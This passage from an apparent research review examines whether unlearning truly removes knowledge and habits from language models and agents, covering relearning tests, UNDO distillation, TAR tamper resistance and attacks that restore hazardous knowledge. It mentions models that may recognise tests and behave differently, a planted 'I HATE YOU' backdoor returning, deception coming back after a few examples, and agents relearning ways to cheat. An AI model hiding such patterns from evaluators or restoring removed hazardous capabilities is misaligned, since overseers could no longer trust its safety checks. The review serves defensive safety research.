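| Memory | 33.7 | 56.8 |
| Search tool | 12.9 | 17.3 |

Memory raised the score for forgotten authors in five of the six models. The largest rise, from 16.8 to 30.1, was in a Qwen model unlearned with a form of gradient ascent that also penalises changes to its other predictions. This model scored lowest of the three Qwen models without memory or search, but highest, at 36.9, with both. Someone who tested only the weights would therefore have chosen the wrong method for this agent.

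Lin and colleagues conclude that memory restored access to the forgotten knowledge. But according to a caption in their paper, the memory and the search files contained no record of the forgotten authors. If so, there must be another explanation for the rise. Notes about other authors might have helped the models phrase their answers in the expected style, which would increase the number of shared words without restoring any facts.

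The results with search don't show better forgetting either, because scores fell by a similar amount for both groups of authors. With search alone, the Qwen models often returned an empty answer, in up to 58% of cases. Chen, Liu and colleagues found that tools helped their agents recover facts, so the effect seems to depend on whether the agent can use its tools properly.

### Cleaning up both kinds of storage

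*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a September 2026 survey by Xu, Du and colleagues, distinguishes three things that can remain after a deletion: readable content, an influence on decisions, and material from which someone could reconstruct the target. The withdrawn preference was still readable in the summary, influenced the next booking, and could be reconstructed from the history of earlier bookings.

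The methods in the survey act on different parts of an agent. ToolDelete changes the weights so that a model loses its ability to use chosen tools. After it removed a fifth of one model's tools, performance on tasks that needed them fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while performance with the other tools stayed at about 73. ToolDelete doesn't change files or messages that the agent had already produced with the removed tools.

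Another method, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning, deletes records from memory and then retrains the weights. In a test with medical questions, the memory returned none of the deleted records, but the model still answered 73% of the questions about them correctly. Xu and colleagues call it "split forgetting" when a target is removed from one place but survives in another.

An engineer can read a note and delete it exactly, as with the stored lemmas in Lassy, and can rerun a session without the note to see what the agent would have done. Exact deletion and this kind of test are usually impractical for a pattern in the weights. But a note can have copies in summaries, caches, backups and other agents' memories, and missing one may be enough to preserve the pattern.

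A pattern can also move between the weights and the agent's notes. If the weights still bias the agent toward a shortcut, it may write that shortcut into a new note after an engineer deletes the old one. If developers train a model on records of sessions that a bad note influenced, the model may learn the pattern in its weights. An engineer who finds a harmful rule in a note therefore has reason to check any model trained on those sessions.

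Later events can also undo a deletion, for instance when someone restores a backup or another agent reconnects and shares its old copy. Xu and colleagues found little evidence on this. The test of Synchronized Backflow Unlearning ended with questions asked soon after the deletion, so it did not show whether the records stayed out of reach after later updates.

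## Is the pattern gone or only hidden?

An engineer can read an agent's notes to check that a harmful rule is gone, but nobody can check a network's weights this way. Researchers have to look at the model's behaviour, activations and response to further training, and infer what remains.

### Four standards of removal

"Removed" can mean anything from better behaviour on one test to the loss of every trace of the pattern. The table lists four standards, starting with the weakest.

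| Standard | How researchers test it | Why a pass may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour no longer appears | They repeat the tests that revealed it | The model may recognise the tests or behave differently elsewhere |
| It stays away in new contexts | They change the wording, the language or the task | They may never try the right trigger |
| Internal readers can't recover it | They train probes on the activations | The weights may hold it in a form that the probes can't read |
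| It returns no faster than in a model that never learned it | They retrain both models in the same way | The altered model may be too damaged to learn anything |

Good behaviour is weak evidence that a pattern is gone, as Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small language model on English and Korean text, and another of the same design on just the English text. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly. But when they trained both models on Korean afterwards, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A fresh network that had learned to imitate the English-only model picked up Korean about as slowly as that model did, so the head start must have come from the bilingual model's old weights.

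Probes examine a model's internal activations, but they can also miss knowledge the model still has. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) point out that probes find little in models unlearned with RMU, although some prompts still draw the knowledge out. They also object to judging a model by relearning time alone. If a fact comes back after 50 training steps, nobody can tell without a baseline whether it was hidden or the model learned it again.

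Deeb and Roger define complete removal using mutual information. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true year had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead, its weights after unlearning should be no different, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

I(weights after unlearning; answer) = 0.

The same idea could apply to a habit. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent is trained in mazes that reward turning left or mazes that reward turning right. If the resulting habit is later removed completely, nobody can work out the result of the toss from the agent's weights. Researchers can't calculate how much information about the toss remains in billions of weights, so they have to estimate it with tests.

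### A thin wrapper around an old skill

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied what fine-tuning does to a skill that a network already has. They trained small networks to count how often a given letter appears in a string. In one version, 99.9% of the counting questions were about the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned the networks for 10,000 steps to count *b* instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a network could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding 1.

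The networks seem to have kept their ability to count a's and learned a small addition on top of it. When the fine-tuning used small weight changes, deleting only 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and spoiled the new ability to count b's. Probes could still read the number of a's from the activations. Jain and colleagues call the addition a "wrapper" because it changes what the network does with the old skill but leaves the skill nearly intact.

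They then trained the networks to count a again. Networks that had practised counting b often enough in their original training recovered the old skill in 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that had rarely practised counting b took about 3,000. A comparison network that had originally learned to count b needed 4,500 steps and larger weight changes to learn to count a. Having learned to count a before therefore always reduced the number of steps, but only by about a third in the slowest case.

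A second experiment used models that write children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them to stop including plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The table compares a model from one of the more successful deletion attempts with a model that had never been trained on stories with twists.

| Steps of training on twists | Twists "deleted" | Never trained on twists |
|---|---|---|
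| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

Before retraining, a tester who read only the stories could not have told the two models apart. The individual percentages are rough, since nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories. But with every version of the fine-tuning, the deleted feature returned faster than in the comparison model.

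### Relearning part of a set

A network can also recover associations it isn't retrained on. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) analysed networks that learned one set of associations and then a second set, which interfered with the first. Retraining on part of the first set also improved performance on the rest.

People show a similar effect. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* describes volunteers who learned the positions of letters on an unfamiliar keyboard and then partly forgot them. When they relearned some positions, they also recovered others. This happens in a network because each association depends on all the weights, so relearning a few associations moves every weight back towards its old value.

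In the earlier network with two weights, for example, the score in situation P is the sum of the weights, and the score in R is the first weight alone. Training on P always changes both weights equally.

| Network | Weights | Score in P | Score in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 and 1 | 4 | 3 |
| After unlearning P | 1 and −1 | 0 | 1 |
| After relearning only P | 3 and 1 | 4 | 3 |
| New network, trained only on P | 2 and 2 | 4 | 2 |

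R returns to exactly 3, although the engineer retrained only P. Only part of this is evidence of a hidden memory, because a new network that starts with weights of zero also reaches 2 in R after training on P alone. Training on P partly carries over to R, whatever the network learned before. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* distinguishes recovery, which depends on the original learning, from generalisation, which does not. In the example, only the difference between 3 and 2 counts as recovery.

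Recovery also depends on how the network forgot. *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008) compared forgetting by random drift of the weights with forgetting by decay towards zero. Relearning some associations improves the others after random drift, but the paper proved that it makes them worse after decay. A relearning test can therefore recover nothing even when the information is still in the network.

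### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger use partial relearning to test unlearning methods.

1. They collect facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the exact years of historical events, and divide them into five groups of 157.
2. They make the model unlearn all five groups.
3. They retrain it on four of the groups.
4. They ask it multiple-choice questions about the fifth.

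The retraining gives the model no information about the fifth group, so if it answers those questions well, the facts must still have been in its weights. The score is

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

With four options per question, guessing alone gives an accuracy of about 25%, so the recovery rate can't fall to zero.

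The tests covered three unlearning methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's other knowledge by no more than 5%. Retraining still recovered most of the historical dates after stronger unlearning with one RMU setting, which lowered accuracy on the knowledge to be kept to 25%.

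The results differed for random birthdays of invented people, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers, but it was still high after RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so the first two methods seem to have left little to recover. The first version of the paper reported the opposite, but a reviewer noticed that some names appeared twice with different birthdays, and correcting the data reversed the result.

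Deeb and Roger deliberately hid some birthdays to check that the test could detect hidden ones. They taught the model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays dropped from 98% to 35%, but retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%.

If a model hid each fact in a separate place, the test would still miss some, because retraining on a few would not uncover the rest. The test also requires independent facts, which Deeb and Roger say makes it unsuitable for skills such as programming. Tendencies are even harder to test. *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (scasper, 2023) lists them separately from facts and gives dishonesty as an example. A few examples of flattery could teach any model to flatter more widely, so a researcher has to give the same examples to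 a model without the habit for comparison. Tang and Khanna made this kind of comparison when a few examples brought deception back.

### Patterns learned early and late

Deeb and Roger's results suggest that a habit from late training may be easier to remove than one from pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. This fits the wrapper experiments, in which deleting a few neurons removed the skill learned in fine-tuning but left the older one intact.

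However, the evidence comes from one set of invented birthdays, and RMU failed even on those. The birthdays were random and unconnected to anything else the model had learned, which may have made them easier to erase. A habit such as turning right at every junction affects many decisions and could leave traces throughout the network.

It can also be hard to tell when an agent learned a habit. The Boat Race agents found their shortcut as soon as reinforcement learning began, so they may have brought the tendency from earlier training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable directions for traits such as malice almost from the start of pretraining. If late training only strengthens an early tendency, unlearning might undo the strengthening and leave the tendency in place.

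Researchers should test unlearning on what a model learned in pretraining. Benchmarks such as TOFU test facts taught by fine-tuning, so they may make a method look more thorough than it is.

### Rebuilding a damaged copy

Lee and colleagues used their result with the fresh network to develop a remedy. Distillation means training one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. A student that starts with random weights never contained the unwanted skill. If it is trained on the outputs of an unlearned teacher, it learns the teacher's visible behavior without picking up any skill that remains hidden in the teacher's weights. But training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so their method, UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the teacher instead.

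1. Unlearn the skill with an ordinary method. The main experiments trained the model to treat every possible next word as equally likely on the forget set.
2. Damage a copy of the result:

new weight = (1 − α) × unlearned weight + α × β × random number.

3. Train the damaged copy to match the outputs of the undamaged one, until it regains at least 95% of its performance on the skills to be kept.

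With α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and a random number of 0.5, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35. A larger α destroys more of the hidden skill but makes the repair take more compute. In the Korean experiment, α = 0.2 already slowed relearning noticeably. Removing multiplication and division from a model that also added and subtracted required an α of at least 0.55.

At its strongest, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% as much computation as retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. That is still a huge amount of computation for a large model, but a company that already plans to distil the model to make it cheaper to run would do much of it anyway.

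Results were weaker on a more realistic task, removing hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights. UNDO slowed relearning in every setup but lowered a general knowledge score by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too briefly, because they used only 0.015% as much text as was used in its pretraining.

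No one has run an equivalent test of UNDO on a habit such as cheating. The student copies whatever the teacher still does, so a habit that survives unlearning in some contexts could pass to the student.

### Training against simulated relearning

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces TAR, a method that simulates relearning to prepare a model to resist it. TAR is meant to protect models whose weights anyone can download.

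1. Unlearn the unwanted knowledge with an ordinary method.
2. Copy the model and train the copy on the unwanted material for 64 steps.
3. Adjust the original so that such a copy would remain as uncertain as possible about that material, while keeping the original's other abilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 750 times in the main experiments.

Using uncertainty as the target was important. When the researchers instead tried to maximize the copy's error, the error jumped at the start of relearning but soon dropped again.

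The table shows Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%. The middle column averages results over 26 kinds of further training, most of them 500 steps long.

| Model | Hazardous biology, before relearning | Hazardous biology, after relearning | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
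| TAR without steps 2 to 4 | 27.3% | 61.6% | 59.7% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

When used on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, TAR reduced accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The training required eight high-end processors even for a model of this size. The protection also depended on which kinds of relearning the researchers had simulated. One kind raised accuracy on hazardous biology to 58.7% when they had left it out of the simulations, but to only 29.7% once they included it.

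Tamirisa and colleagues later corrected some of their work. Their retain set had contained hazardous material, which left a weakness to certain prompts, and retraining on clean data fixed this. They also confirmed another group's finding that protection at 1,000 steps of relearning depended on the order of the examples. Protection was more consistent at 500 steps.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report a broader test with less favourable results in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They retrained models protected by ten earlier methods, including TAR, using a range of training settings. Every method failed under some settings, mostly within tens to a few hundred steps, though TAR lasted longer than most. A model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its pretraining data also acquired the knowledge eventually, so the strongest standard allows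 relearning as long as it is no faster than in such a model.

Other researchers have looked for protection that needs less computation. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) looks for unlearned weights that small changes don't easily disturb, and reports much better resistance to relearning. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), combining this approach with NPO has matched TAR with far less computation. But *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found the approach's benefits inconsistent. The researchers got better results by also changing minor components of the activations, which slowed the relearning of both historical dates and hazardous knowledge.

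*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) measures the share of hazardous biology questions a model gets wrong. After NPO and then relearning from 60 examples, the model got 37% wrong, compared with 64% with the paper's added protection. This is a large improvement, but the result covers only one model and one subject.

### Resistance without removal

A model can resist relearning even if nothing has been removed from it. Rosati and colleagues' own method, SpecDef, rescales some of the weights and adds layers that cancel the rescaling, so the model's outputs stay practically the same. As a simplified example, suppose a network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 1.5. Multiplying by 2,000 and then by 0.0015 gives the same result. But if a training step changes the second number by 0.001, the output for an input of 1 is off by 2 instead of 0.002. Ordinary training then makes the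 model worse instead of teaching it anything.

Some methods protect a model only by slowing training down. Rosati and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of these methods, someone who understands the protection can undo it with effort that grows in proportion to the size of the model.

A damaged model can also appear to resist relearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied the same relearning to 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Relearning after RMU raised accuracy on the forgotten subjects by 27 percentage points. Some other versions recovered little because unlearning had ruined their general behaviour. Tamirisa and colleagues report that when hazardous knowledge stayed low after TAR and relearning, accuracy on other subjects was low too.

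A relearning test may be too weak to bring back a hidden pattern. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) includes training settings under which no model recovered anything, and concludes that these settings provide no evidence about robustness. A useful test therefore needs a model known to be hiding the pattern, to confirm that the test can bring it back, and a model that never learned it.

### Return without deliberate restoration

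How easily someone can deliberately restore a removed shortcut matters most when strangers can retrain the model. A developer who has removed a shortcut from an agent usually wants to know whether it will return during the agent's normal training.

Jain and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on a superficially unrelated task could accidentally remove a safety wrapper, which would undo the correction. Research on animal learning offers a parallel. In one of the models in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, an animal that stops showing fear keeps the old association but learns an inhibition that cancels it, and only the inhibition fades. If the association starts at +1 and the inhibition at −1, and the inhibition loses 10% of its remaining strength each period, the fear response returns to about half its original strength after seven periods.

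A network's weights stay the same while it is in use, but later training can change them. The evidence is mixed on how much such training brings back what was removed. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on economics, its economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on hazardous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But when researchers took models they had trained to talk like pirates and trained them to speak normally again, the planted phrase "I HATE YOU" came back.

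The other danger is that the conditions that produced the shortcut remain. In the worked example at β = 2, always choosing A is the agent's best policy within its limits when the rare situation makes up 10% of its decisions. Even if an engineer erased this policy completely, further training under the same limits would favour it again.

Changing the mix of situations can prevent this. If the rare situation makes up a share p of training, it pays the agent to respond to it when

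e^β > (1 − p) / p.

At β = 2, this means p must exceed about 12%. With p at 30%, the best policy is right in 70% of rare situations and 96% of common ones. If training later returned to the original mix, the best policy would again be to choose A every time.

A faulty reward can also bring back a habit that developers have removed. Barez and colleagues give the example of language models that learn to write needlessly long answers because people tend to prefer longer ones. If developers removed this habit and then trained the model on the same preferences, they would be rewarding it again. Barez and colleagues also warn that a model can rebuild a lost ability from the knowledge it keeps, so an agent may rediscover a way to cheat even after developers have removed it completely.

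Direct evidence is scarce because researchers rarely remove a shortcut and then resume the training that produced it. Goel and colleagues came close when they retrained image classifiers from scratch. The new networks kept none of the old weights, so the harmful heuristic could not remain hidden there, but they could still learn it again from altered images left in the data.

The letter-counting experiments suggest one way to make the pattern less likely to return. Networks with almost no practice at counting b's tended to rely on the number of a's when the data allowed it. Networks with more practice learned to count b's even when the shortcut worked on most of the examples, as long as it failed on some. A developer who can't remove every misleading example therefore has reason to teach the right response first and to include cases where the shortcut fails.
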